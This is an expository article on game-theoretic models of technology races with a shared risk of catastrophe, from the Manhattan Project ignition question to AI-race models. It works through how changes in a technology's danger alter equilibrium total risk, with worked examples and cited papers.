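# How the danger of catastrophe affects equilibria in technology races

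## Races in which everyone shares the risk

A technology race is a contest among firms, laboratories or states to be first with a new technology. In most races, the worst outcome for a competitor is losing. But some technologies can cause a shared disaster, which harms every competitor no matter who caused it. A pathogen that escapes from one country's weapons laboratory can spread to other countries, and a false alarm in one side's warning system can start a nuclear war that ruins both. Economists and political scientists study these races with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. One of their central questions is how the probability of disaster changes when the technology becomes safer or more dangerous. The answer is not obvious, because competitors may respond to the change by speeding up, taking less care or leaving the race.

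An early case comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at the University of California, Berkeley, whether a fission explosion might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei and set off a chain reaction through the atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that Robert Oppenheimer took a train to discuss the matter with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, while Hans Bethe estimated the probability as very low. Accounts differ on how long the worry lasted. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) write in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper on races between states, that the physicists remained worried until the first test in July 1945. But in an interview reproduced in Horgan's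 *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe calls the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and says that Teller was very quickly convinced, though Compton, who had not seen the calculations, stayed uneasy. The project went ahead, in part because the United States feared that Nazi Germany was building its own bomb. Unlike a German bomb, which would have threatened Germany's enemies, a chain reaction through the atmosphere would have killed the Germans too.

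### The contrast with patent races

Economists had a theory of technology races long before anyone added a disaster to it. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, supposed that a number of identical firms each pay once for research. The payment buys a firm a random completion date, and the firm with the earliest date takes the whole prize. Write h₁, h₂ and so on for the rates at which the firms tend to make the discovery, and H for the sum of these rates. The probability that firm i has won by time t is then

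(hᵢ / H) × (1 − exp(−Ht)).

The first factor is the firm's share of the total rate, and the second is the probability that somebody has made the discovery by then. Rivals hurt a firm only by making the discovery first.

In some models of this family, the rival hardly matters. In Harris and Vickers's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), two players compete for an indivisible prize that goes to the first to cross a finishing line. The eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and when competition does affect its behaviour, the effect is limited to the first stage. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a firm's chance of discovery depends on the total time it has spent on research. An arbitrarily small head start keeps followers out, provided that both firms would lose money if they both continued until a discovery.

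Results like these seem unlikely to hold when a disaster would harm everyone. They assume that a laggard is harmless once beaten, but a developer with no prospect of winning can still destroy what the leader has won. Stafford and colleagues also describe a motive that is absent from patent races. Apart from wanting to win, a player may deploy a risky technology early to stop its rival from deploying it recklessly. The waste also differs from that in much of the patent literature, where society loses the money that the beaten firms spent on research. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, both players lose because one or both of them cut corners with a technology that endangers them both.

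Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make the same distinction in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They trace their model to Loury and to Harris and Vickers, among others, but say theirs differs because research creates a risk of disaster that all firms share.

### Hazard rates and survival

The hazard rate of an event is the probability per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. In Loury's patent race, h is the hazard rate of discovery, and each firm spends money to raise its own. In a race with a shared disaster, the relevant hazard rate is that of the disaster, and a higher rate is worse for everyone.

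Let λ(s) be the hazard rate of disaster at time s. Over a very short interval ds, the probability of getting through safely is about 1 − λ(s)ds. To reach time t without a disaster the competitors must get through every such interval in turn, so these probabilities multiply. As the intervals shrink, the product approaches

Pr(no disaster by time t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds).

The integral is the accumulated hazard, which is the hazard rate summed over time. If the rate stays at 5 per cent a year for ten years, the accumulated hazard is 0.5 and the probability of survival is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. The probability of a disaster within the decade is therefore about 39 per cent. Adding up the yearly figures would give 50 per cent, which is too high because a disaster in the sixth year can happen only if the first five have passed without one.

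Fudenberg and Koh use this formula for a race between two firms. Their hazard rate is zero while the more advanced firm is at or below a safety threshold, a level of capability that society knows how to handle and that rises steadily with time. Above the threshold, the rate is positive and never falls as the firm moves further beyond it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard depends only on the more advanced firm's position, so a follower who catches up adds nothing to it. In other models, including the small game below, every racer adds a risk of its own.

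### What counts as an equilibrium

Game theorists predict behaviour by looking for an equilibrium. A strategy is a plan that specifies what a player will do in every situation that might arise. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by deviating alone. All the players may still prefer another outcome that none of them can bring about by changing only their own strategy. A game can also have several Nash equilibria, in which case the definition does not give a single prediction.

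In a race that unfolds over time, a Nash equilibrium can depend on a bluff. Suppose that a developer threatens to release an untested system the moment its rival pulls ahead. If the rival believes this and stays back, the developer never has to act on the threat. The two strategies can then form a Nash equilibrium even though the developer would do better to give way if the rival did pull ahead. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such bluffs. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) defines it as a set of strategies that form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history of play, including those that nobody expects.

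That still allows a great many equilibria in long games, because players can support all sorts of behaviour with credible threats of later punishment. Markov-perfect equilibrium reduces the number. It is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which every player uses a Markov strategy, which depends on the past only through the "state" of the game, meaning everything about the past that still affects payoffs. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, the state consists of the two firms' capabilities and the safety threshold. A firm that follows a Markov strategy responds in the same way whenever these three numbers are the same, whether its rival kept or broke a promise last year.

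Maskin and Tirole defend the restriction to Markov strategies partly on the ground that it describes the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality. But players who use these strategies cannot punish a breach that left no trace in the state, so the fear of such punishment cannot deter anyone. Maskin and Tirole also quote the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein's complaint that, in bargaining models with similar strategies, a player may see the other side demand 60 per cent of the surplus seventeen times in a row and still expect a demand of 50 per cent the next time. They reply that a player who learns from these demands must have been unsure of the other's preferences to begin with, and that such games call for a version of Markov-perfect equilibrium in which beliefs change with experience. That reply is reasonable, but it means that the plain version explains little about how rivals come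 to trust each other.

Comparative statics is the study of how equilibrium outcomes change with a parameter, which is a quantity that the players take as given. In Loury's patent race, for example, the parameter can be the number of firms. When more firms enter, each spends less on research in equilibrium, but the first discovery arrives sooner on average because the additional firms more than make up for the smaller effort of each. An observer who followed only one firm could therefore wrongly conclude that competition slows research across the industry. This analysis assumes a stability condition, that when one firm raises its research a little, the others cut theirs only a little.

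### The two-developer game

A small game can show most of what matters in races with a shared disaster. Two developers, A and B, simultaneously make a single choice between racing (developing as fast as possible, or without costly safety measures) and restraint (limiting development to what is safe). The winner receives 1 and the loser 0, unless a disaster happens, in which case both receive −L.

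The rules for who wins and what goes wrong are these:

- If both hold back, there is no disaster and each wins half the time.
- If one races alone, it causes a disaster with probability p. Otherwise it wins for certain.
- If both race, each independently causes a disaster with probability p. If neither does, each wins half the time.

When both hold back, each expects 1/2. A lone racer gets 1 with probability 1 − p and −L with probability p, so it expects 1 − p − pL. Its rival gets 0 if all goes well and −L if not, so it expects −pL. When both race, they avoid disaster only if both attempts go well, which has probability (1 − p)². Each then has an even chance of the prize. With the remaining probability, 1 − (1 − p)², each gets −L. The table lists A's payoff first in each cell and B's second.

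| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 1/2, 1/2 | −pL, 1 − p − pL |
| A races | 1 − p − pL, −pL | (1 − p)²/2 − [1 − (1 − p)²]L for each |

With L = 1 and p = 0.3 the table becomes:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.3, 0.4 |
| A races | 0.4, −0.3 | −0.265, −0.265 |

In the last cell, both attempts go well with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so each developer expects 0.49/2 = 0.245 from the prize and −0.51 from the disaster.

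L is how much worse disaster is than defeat for a developer, divided by how much better victory is than defeat. At L = 1, the two differences are equal. A developer that sees its rival's victory as almost as terrible as a disaster has an L close to zero. Compton was at the other extreme, if Pearl Buck's account of her 1959 interview with him is accurate. She reported him as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind, although Bethe later protested that she had completely misunderstood him.

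If p is zero, the game becomes a contest for a prize, much like a patent race in which research costs nothing. The two payoffs then always add up to 1, and the developers' choices affect only how the prize is divided. With p = 0.3 and L = 1, the payoffs add up to 1 if both developers hold back, 0.1 if one races, and −0.53 if both race. A patent race in which firms pay for their research can also destroy value, but there each firm bears its own costs. In this game, a developer that holds back can lose 0.3 because the other one races.

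The game is simpler than real races, in which developers can choose how much care to take, can watch and react to one another, and may find that holding back reduces the risk without removing it. It also assumes that the two attempts are independent, which affects the payoffs. If two racers together ran only the same risk as one, as when only the more advanced developer's position counts, each would expect 0.7/2 − 0.3 = 0.05 when both race, instead of the −0.265 in the table.

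### Danger and total risk

Everyday speech uses the word "risk" for two different quantities in such a model. Danger is how likely the technology is to cause a disaster for given behaviour. In the two-developer game it is p, a parameter the developers take as given. Total risk is the probability of disaster when everyone plays an equilibrium, so it depends on what the developers do as well as on p. In 1942, for example, no decision in Washington or Berlin could alter how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, but the probability that the atmosphere would burn also depended on whether anybody set off a bomb.

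At p = 0.3, the probability of disaster is 0 if both developers hold back, 0.3 if one races and 0.51 if both race. The total risk therefore depends both on p and on which of these combinations the developers play, and p also affects which combinations are equilibria. As a result, a more dangerous technology can carry a lower total risk. If both developers race for a technology with p = 0.15, the probability of disaster is 1 − 0.85², or about 0.28, whereas a technology with p = 0.3 causes no disaster if neither developer races for it.

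The distinction is easier to miss in models that run over time, because a hazard rate looks like a property of the technology. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, the danger is the whole schedule that assigns a hazard rate to each distance above the safety threshold. The firms choose the distance, so they partly determine the rate they face at any moment. Someone who saw only that rate, or a record of accidents, could not tell a fairly safe technology developed recklessly from a very dangerous one developed carefully.

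## Three ways in which a change in danger changes total risk

Let R(p, s) be the total risk when danger is p and the players use the equilibrium strategies s. Since p also influences s, a change in danger can reach total risk by three routes:

- The direct effect is the change in R when p changes and every strategy stays as it was.
- The adjustment effect is the change in R because players alter their choices within the same kind of equilibrium, for instance by testing a little longer before each release.
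- The equilibrium-set effect is the change in R because an equilibrium appears or disappears, or because the players move from one equilibrium to another.

Any choice of R is an assumption about how disasters happen. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses two such assumptions. In its base case, each player may cause a disaster independently, so the probability of safety is the product of the players' individual probabilities of safety. In the alternative, only the winner can cause a disaster, so the probability of safety is the average of these probabilities, weighted by each player's chance of winning. The two-developer game follows the base case. Under the alternative, two racers with p = 0.3 would create a total risk of 30 per cent instead of 51 per cent.

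### What a derivative shows and what it misses

Suppose that one equilibrium exists over a whole range of danger and that the players' choices, s₁ and s₂, change smoothly along it. The chain rule then gives

dR/dp = ∂R/∂p + (∂R/∂s₁)(ds₁/dp) + (∂R/∂s₂)(ds₂/dp).

The term ∂R/∂p is the direct effect, and the rest is the adjustment effect. Each player's part of the adjustment effect is the effect of its choice on total risk multiplied by the effect of danger on its choice. If players take more care as danger rises, the adjustment effect is negative and works against the direct effect.

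A laboratory's response to a change in danger can even cancel the direct effect. The example in *Notes on risk compensation* has a single laboratory and no rival. Others do an amount S of safety work, and the laboratory then chooses the capability C of the system it deploys. The probability of survival is exp(−C/S), so a lower S means a more dangerous technology. The laboratory gets C + k if there is no catastrophe and 0 if there is one, where k is the value to it of life without the technology. When k is zero, its best choice is C = S. With S = 10 it chooses C = 10, and the total risk is 1 − exp(−1), or 63 per cent. If S doubled to 20 and C stayed at 10, the total risk would fall to 39 per cent, which is the direct effect. But the laboratory raises C to 20, and the risk returns to 63 per cent. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* opens with a similar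 story, in which researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems safer and tell everyone, but some years later the deployed systems are just as risky as before.

The equilibrium-set effect is absent from the chain rule. Let p* be the level of danger at which racing stops being an equilibrium, and suppose that the players race up to that point and hold back beyond it. Below p*, total risk follows one curve, and above p* it follows another. A derivative gives the slope of whichever curve the players are on. It contains no information about the gap between the curves, which is

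R(p*, restraint) − R(p*, racing).

Total risk jumps at p*, so it has no derivative there. Someone could therefore measure very accurately how risk responds to small changes in danger while everybody races, and have no warning that risk would collapse if danger changed slightly more.

### Solving the two-developer game

To find the equilibria of the two-developer game, take developer A and ask what it should do against each choice by B.

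Suppose first that B holds back. If A holds back too, it expects 1/2. If it races, then with probability 1 − p it gets 1 instead, a gain of 1/2, and with probability p it gets −L instead, a loss of L + 1/2. Holding back is at least as good as racing when

p(L + 1/2) ≥ (1 − p)/2, which simplifies to p ≥ 1/(2 + 2L).

Both developers are in the same position, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium exactly when p is at least 1/(2 + 2L).

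Now suppose that B races. If B's attempt goes wrong, A gets −L whatever it does, so A only needs to think about the case in which B's attempt goes well. In that case A gets 0 by holding back. By racing, it has an even chance of the prize with probability 1 − p, a gain of 1/2, and it gets −L with probability p, a loss of L. Racing is at least as good as holding back when

(1 − p)/2 ≥ pL, which simplifies to p ≤ 1/(1 + 2L).

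Mutual racing is an equilibrium exactly when p is at most 1/(1 + 2L).

Racing brings the same gain of 1/2 whether the rival races or holds back, but the possible loss differs. If the rival holds back, a developer already has an even chance of the prize, and racing puts that chance at risk. If the rival races successfully, the developer has no chance of the prize unless it races too, so it has less to lose. It will therefore accept more danger when its rival races, with p up to 1/(1 + 2L), than when its rival holds back, with p up to 1/(2 + 2L). Between these two values lies the coexistence region, in which both developers racing and both holding back are equilibria. One developer racing while the other holds back is never an equilibrium, because the first would race only if p were at or below the smaller value, and the second would hold back only if p were at or above the larger one.

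With L = 1, the cutoffs are 0.25 and 0.333, and they divide the game into three regimes.

| Danger p (L = 1) | Equilibria | Total risk | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Both race | 0 to 43.75% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.25 to 0.333 | Both race, or both hold back | 43.75% to 55.6%, or 0 | Stag hunt |
| Above 0.333 | Both hold back | 0 | Restraint dominant |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The race has this form at p = 0.2. Against a rival that holds back, a developer gets 0.6 by racing and 0.5 by holding back. Against a rival that races, it gets −0.04 by racing and −0.2 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, but if both race, each gets −0.04 instead of the 0.5 each would get if both held back. At p = 0 there is no dilemma, because mutual racing also gives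 each developer 0.5. In a stag hunt, each player prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. The payoffs at p = 0.3 in the previous section have this form. At p = 0.35, holding back gives a developer 0.5 rather than 0.3 against a rival that holds back, and −0.35 rather than −0.366 against one that races. Holding back is then dominant, meaning that it is better whatever the rival does.

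*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* derives the same lower cutoff from a slightly different game, in which nothing happens if nobody builds. The game switches from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a disaster probability of 1/(1 + r), where r is how much worse disaster is than mutual restraint, divided by how much better winning is. If r is 9, the switch comes at 10 per cent, and if r is 99, at 1 per cent. In the two-developer game with L = 1, disaster is 1.5 worse than mutual restraint and winning is 0.5 better, so r is 3 and the switch comes at 0.25.

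The essay's model has no upper cutoff short of certain disaster, because it assumes that only the winner's system matters. If the two-developer game makes the same assumption, a developer facing a racer gets −pL by holding back and (1 − p)/2 − pL by racing. The risk of disaster is the same either way, so racing is better for every p below 1. In a comment under the essay, its author notes that if a loser's system can also cause a disaster, restraint can be the only equilibrium in the upper part of the range. The third regime therefore depends on the assumption that a second racer adds risk.

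The coexistence region has one more equilibrium, in which each developer chooses at random whether to race. At p = 0.3, each races with a probability of about 74 per cent, which gives a total risk of about 40 per cent. This equilibrium is fragile, because a developer does better to race for certain if it thinks its rival is even slightly more likely to race than the equilibrium probability, and to hold back if it thinks its rival is even slightly less likely to. The rest of this analysis therefore omits it.

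### The total-risk curve

When danger rises from 0.20 to 0.24 with L = 1, racing remains the only equilibrium, so both developers still race. Total risk rises from 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent, to 1 − 0.76², or 42.2 per cent. The whole increase is a direct effect. This game has no adjustment effect, because a developer who races cannot adjust how carefully it does so.

If danger rises further, to 0.35, and both developers keep racing, total risk would reach 57.8 per cent, a direct effect of about 15.5 percentage points. But racing is no longer an equilibrium, so both developers hold back and total risk falls to zero. The equilibrium-set effect is therefore −57.8 points, and the net change is −42.2 points. The split between the two effects would be different if the developers' change in behaviour were counted before the rise in danger.

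Total risk is low when p is small because each attempt is unlikely to cause a disaster. It rises along the curve 1 − (1 − p)² until p = 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.333, it either continues along the curve or is zero, depending on which equilibrium the developers play. Beyond 0.333 it is zero because nobody attempts the technology. Total risk is therefore highest at an intermediate level of danger, somewhere between 0.25 and 0.333, where it can reach 55.6 per cent.

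The height and position of the peak depend on L. When L = 4, disaster is much worse than defeat, the cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.111, and total risk never exceeds 21 per cent. When L = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.333 and 0.5, and total risk can reach 75 per cent. A low L corresponds to high enmity, which Stafford and colleagues define as how bad a player thinks a rival's win is compared with a disaster. They find the same pattern in a much richer game, where the peak of total risk becomes higher and shifts towards greater danger as enmity rises.

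Stafford and colleagues also split the effect of danger, but into two parts. In their game, two states learn about a technology over time, through three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version that its knowledge allows, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Danger is the probability that one deployment of the most capable version causes a disaster. The first-order effect of greater danger is the rise in total risk while strategies stay constant. The second-order effect is the fall in total risk that occurs when greater danger makes a more cautious set of strategies an equilibrium. Stafford and colleagues do not need a separate category for smooth adjustment, because their players choose among a few separate versions and so can change their behaviour only in steps.

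In their example with low enmity, one state starts ahead of the other. When danger is below about 17 per cent, the only equilibrium they find is one in which both states always deploy the most capable version, and total risk climbs steeply with danger. At about 17 per cent, total risk drops because there is now an equilibrium in which the laggard waits and the states use the most capable version only if they draw level. Total risk then climbs again, but less steeply, because the states use that version less often. At about 20 per cent, total risk drops once more and then stays flat, because nobody deploys the most capable version before mastering the technology. The size of the direct effect thus depends on what the players are doing, and is zero if nobody uses the technology.

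Stafford and colleagues prove a result of this kind for states that are level. Under certain conditions on the other parameters, total risk rises strictly until danger reaches a threshold, then drops to a lower but still positive value and stays there. The players still deploy the weaker version, which also carries some risk, so total risk need not fall to zero as it does in the two-developer game.

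When several equilibria exist, Stafford and colleagues always report the one with the lowest total risk, so their curves drop where a safer equilibrium appears, which may not be where the riskier one ceases to exist. Under this convention, the curve of the two-developer game would fall to zero at 0.25 instead of 0.333, and its peak would be just under 44 per cent instead of 55.6. They acknowledge that some real competitors may fail to coordinate on the safer strategies. In their computations, the gap between the safest and the most dangerous equilibrium is widest when the incentive to trade safety for performance is moderate.

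### Hard cases for the three definitions

#### A tiny change at a cutoff

Suppose both developers race at p = 0.333 and danger rises by 0.001. The direct effect raises total risk by about 0.13 percentage points, while the equilibrium-set effect lowers it by more than 55 points. The second effect is this large even though each developer is almost indifferent at the cutoff. If its rival races, a developer expects a payoff of about −0.33 whether or not it races. But each is indifferent only about its own choice, and if both stop racing, each expects 0.5.

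When danger rises past the lower cutoff of 0.25, restraint becomes an equilibrium, but racing remains one, and two developers who are already racing have no individual reason to stop. Total risk may therefore stay on the upper branch, at about 44 per cent. A new equilibrium gives players the opportunity to change what they do, but they are forced to change only when their current equilibrium disappears. Likewise, if danger falls, developers who hold back at p = 0.35 can go on doing so until it drops below 0.25, when restraint stops being an equilibrium.

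#### An equilibrium that survives but is abandoned

Suppose both developers race at p = 0.29, so that total risk is 49.6 per cent. Danger then rises to 0.30, and both developers become alarmed and hold back, although racing is still an equilibrium and the set of equilibria has not changed. The direct effect is +1.4 points. The remaining −51 points belong to the equilibrium-set effect, because the players have moved from one equilibrium to another. That label is a little loose, since the set is the same, but it would be worse to count the move as adjustment, because neither developer would have wanted to make it alone.

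Such a move may or may not be an effect of the change in danger. If the developers hold back because of the alarming news, the change in danger caused the fall in risk. If they hold back because they have just signed a treaty that was years in preparation, the timing is a coincidence, and only the 1.4 points are due to danger. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which one occurred.

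#### Continuous choices

When players can choose any degree of speed or care, a gradual adjustment may look like a switch. If k = 10 in the single-laboratory example, life without the technology has some value. The laboratory then deploys nothing when S is 10 or less, and chooses C = S − 10 when S is higher. An observer who recorded only whether the laboratory deploys would see a switch at S = 10. But total risk rises gradually from that point, to about 1 per cent at S = 10.1 and about 15 per cent at S = 12, where C = 2. It rises gradually because the laboratory has one best choice for each S, and that choice changes continuously as S increases.

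The same mistake is possible in a race. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance at a constant speed until each stops for good. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, then in every equilibrium the leader stops by the point where the proportional gain in profit from going further no longer exceeds the hazard rate. A slightly higher hazard rate normally brings this limit slightly closer. But someone who checked on one fixed date might find the firms still advancing at one hazard rate and stopped at a slightly higher one, even though the stopping point had hardly moved.

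One can distinguish an adjustment from a move between separate equilibria, such as those of the two-developer game, by considering smaller and smaller changes in danger. The resulting change in behaviour also shrinks if it is an adjustment, but not if it is a move between equilibria.

The test fails when the equilibria form a continuous range. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) analyses such a game. Each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its own version of a technology. Looser restrictions improve its chance of winning, but a catastrophe strikes everyone if the loosest version exceeds some unknown limit. In any equilibrium in pure strategies, all players choose the same level, since a player with tighter restrictions than the loosest player could loosen them without adding to the risk. It is always an equilibrium for everyone to choose the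 loosest possible level, because a player who tightened its restrictions alone would reduce its chance of winning without making anyone safer. Tighter levels can also be equilibria.

Suppose two identical players each get 1 for victory, 0 for defeat and −1 in a catastrophe. A player at level x beats a rival at level y with probability x³/(x³ + y³), and the probability of catastrophe is d(x − 1) when the higher level x exceeds a safe level of 1. Under Polborn's conditions, the safest equilibrium is at x = (1 + d)/(3d), provided that this is above 1. Raising d from 0.20 to 0.25 therefore lowers x from 2 to 1.67 and total risk from 20 per cent to 16.7 per cent.

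When d rises from 0.20 to 0.25, however, x = 2 remains an equilibrium. If the players stay there, total risk rises to 25 per cent, which is a purely direct effect. If both move to x = 1.67, total risk falls, but neither can gain by moving alone. The fall is therefore an equilibrium-set effect, even though risk does not jump and the fall would be smaller for a smaller change in d. The distinction between an equilibrium-set effect and adjustment is less clear when d falls from 0.25 to 0.20 while the players are at 1.67. Each then has its own reason to loosen its restrictions, and both drift up towards 2. This drift resembles adjustment in every respect except that the old equilibrium has disappeared, and which name to give it seems a matter of convention.

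### Total risk and the players' welfare

Total risk and the players' payoffs need not move in opposite directions, but in the two-developer game they do. Whenever both developers make the same choice, each expects 1/2 − R(1/2 + L), so its payoff depends only on total risk and falls as risk rises. With L = 1, each expects −0.04 at p = 0.20, −0.13 at p = 0.24 and 0.5 at p = 0.35. Both developers would therefore be better off if the technology became more dangerous, with p rising from 0.24 to 0.35. A single decision-maker could not gain from greater danger in this way. The laboratory in the earlier example can always leave C unchanged when S rises, so a safer technology never makes it worse off by its own reckoning.

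A change that raises total risk can also make the laboratory better off. With k = 10, doubling S from 20 to 40 leads it to raise C from 10 to 30. Total risk rises from 39 to 53 per cent, but the laboratory's expected payoff also rises, from about 12 to about 19, because it gets much more from the technology if all goes well. The two-developer game lacks this trade-off, since someone receives the whole prize even if both developers hold back.

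In other races, players lose something they value by holding back. Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, assume that profits grow when both firms advance together. At low levels of danger, each firm therefore does better when both race than when both pace, even though only racing risks disaster. If the firms start level on the safety threshold, only joint racing can last, as in the lowest regime of the two-developer game, but the firms are not in a prisoner's dilemma. A rule that forced both to pace would eliminate the risk and lower both firms' expected profits.

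Competitors may also race when they would be better off if nobody succeeded. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a critical market size for firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below this size, but in larger markets they race even though achieving it has a negative expected value. The payoffs in these models include the losses of people outside the race only if the modeller adds them. Fudenberg and Koh leave them out, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of society's losses into account.

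## How players adjust while the type of equilibrium stays the same

Developers in the two-developer game can only race or hold back. Real developers also decide how many tests to run, how to divide their staff between speed and safety, and how far to take a technology before they stop. These choices allow an adjustment effect that can outweigh the direct effect of a change in danger.

### Safety and the size of a lead

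*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016) models n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

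A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity on a scale from 0 to 1. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In terms of L from the two-developer game, e = 1/(1 + L), so L = 1 corresponds to e = 0.5.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and let Δ be the leader's capability minus the runner-up's. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by going below s − Δ, and its payoff would then be at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It is content to lose when

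(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing the race, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the total risk is 40 per cent. With the same lead and enmity of 1, it chooses 0.3, and the risk is 70 per cent. (When e is below 1, there are also less safe equilibria, in which the runner-up keeps its own safety so low that it would regret winning. Armstrong and colleagues leave these out.)

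The leader's safety changes smoothly with its lead and with enmity, so a small drop in enmity makes the leader slightly more careful. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, apply the formula to an agreement under which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. If the firms value these donations as much as their own profits, a promise to give away half the prize halves the effective enmity. In the example with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, that would reduce the risk from 70 to 40 per cent.

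### What the teams know

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from the range between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Cutting safety can raise a team's score by at most 1, so a high μ means that capability matters more than cutting corners. When capabilities are public and μ is no greater than e, the total risk is

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

This is 1 minus the leader's average safety, since the average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1).

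If no team knows any capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team's expected gain is εse/μ. But the cut also adds a risk of ε if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so it loses ε/n in expectation. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, the teams choose full safety.

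A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weak teams take more risk than strong ones. The table shows the total risk in all three cases for μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| All capabilities | 42% | 67% |

More knowledge makes the race riskier here, which Armstrong and colleagues call a curse of too much information. A team that knows nothing prepares for an average race, in which cutting corners gains little, but two teams that know they are nearly level have a strong reason to cut corners. But when enmity and μ are low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. With two teams and both parameters at 0.5, the risk is 50 per cent if the teams know nothing, 78 per cent if each knows only its own capability and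 67 per cent if each knows both teams' capabilities.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft, trace the danger of public knowledge to the original model's extreme assumption that even the smallest lead in score guarantees victory. In their version, there are two players, and the one with the lower score sometimes wins. Public knowledge then makes players compete harder if they learn that they are close, but relax if they learn that they are far apart. They find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive. The result about information therefore seems less secure than the simpler one about enmity, which also holds in their version.

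### Adding danger to the model

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, disaster comes only from the winner cutting corners. Its probability ranges from zero for a fully careful winner to one for a wholly careless winner, whatever the technology. The parameter μ describes how much teams gain by cutting corners. No parameter represents the danger of the technology itself, so the model cannot show a direct effect of that danger.

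A small extension, which is not in their paper, supplies the missing parameter. Let the probability of disaster be d(1 − s), so that d is danger and d = 1 gives the original model. Let S be the probability that the leader's project succeeds. To overtake, the runner-up must take Δ less care than the leader, so its own project would succeed with probability S − dΔ at best. It is content to lose when (1 − e)S is at least S − dΔ. The leader can therefore reach S = dΔ/e, which makes the total risk

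1 − dΔ/e.

Total risk now falls as danger rises. For example, with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, if d rose from 0.8 to 0.9 and the leader kept its safety level at 0.35, the risk would rise from 52 to 58.5 per cent. But overtaking has become more dangerous for the runner-up, so the leader can raise its safety to 0.49, and the risk falls to 46 per cent.

The formula applies only when d is above about 0.77. At lower levels of danger, the runner-up gives up all safety, and the leader chooses 0.3, the most care it can take and still stay ahead. A small change in danger then changes neither team's choice, so total risk rises in proportion to d.

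### More competitors

In the table above, five teams create more risk than two at every level of knowledge. With more teams, the best two are closer together on average, so the leader has less room for caution. But when teams know only their own capabilities, adding teams can reduce the risk. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, two teams create a risk of 3 per cent and five create a risk of 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

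In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that each divide a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the probability that AGI brings disaster. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and, once it arrives, is more likely to bring disaster.

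Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, derives a condition that separates the reasons for speed. Each of N laboratories chooses what share of its computing power to spend on research that makes AI more capable. Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay by all the laboratories would lower the accumulated hazard. In a symmetric equilibrium where the laboratories do not go as fast as they possibly can,

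V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning, and π is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's final value. If the laboratories had to choose one common speed, they would choose the one at which V = r. Competing laboratories go faster for two reasons. A laboratory that slows down alone removes only one Nth of the hazard that a common delay would remove, which turns r into Nr. It also loses some of its chance at the prize, which adds κ(N − 1)π.

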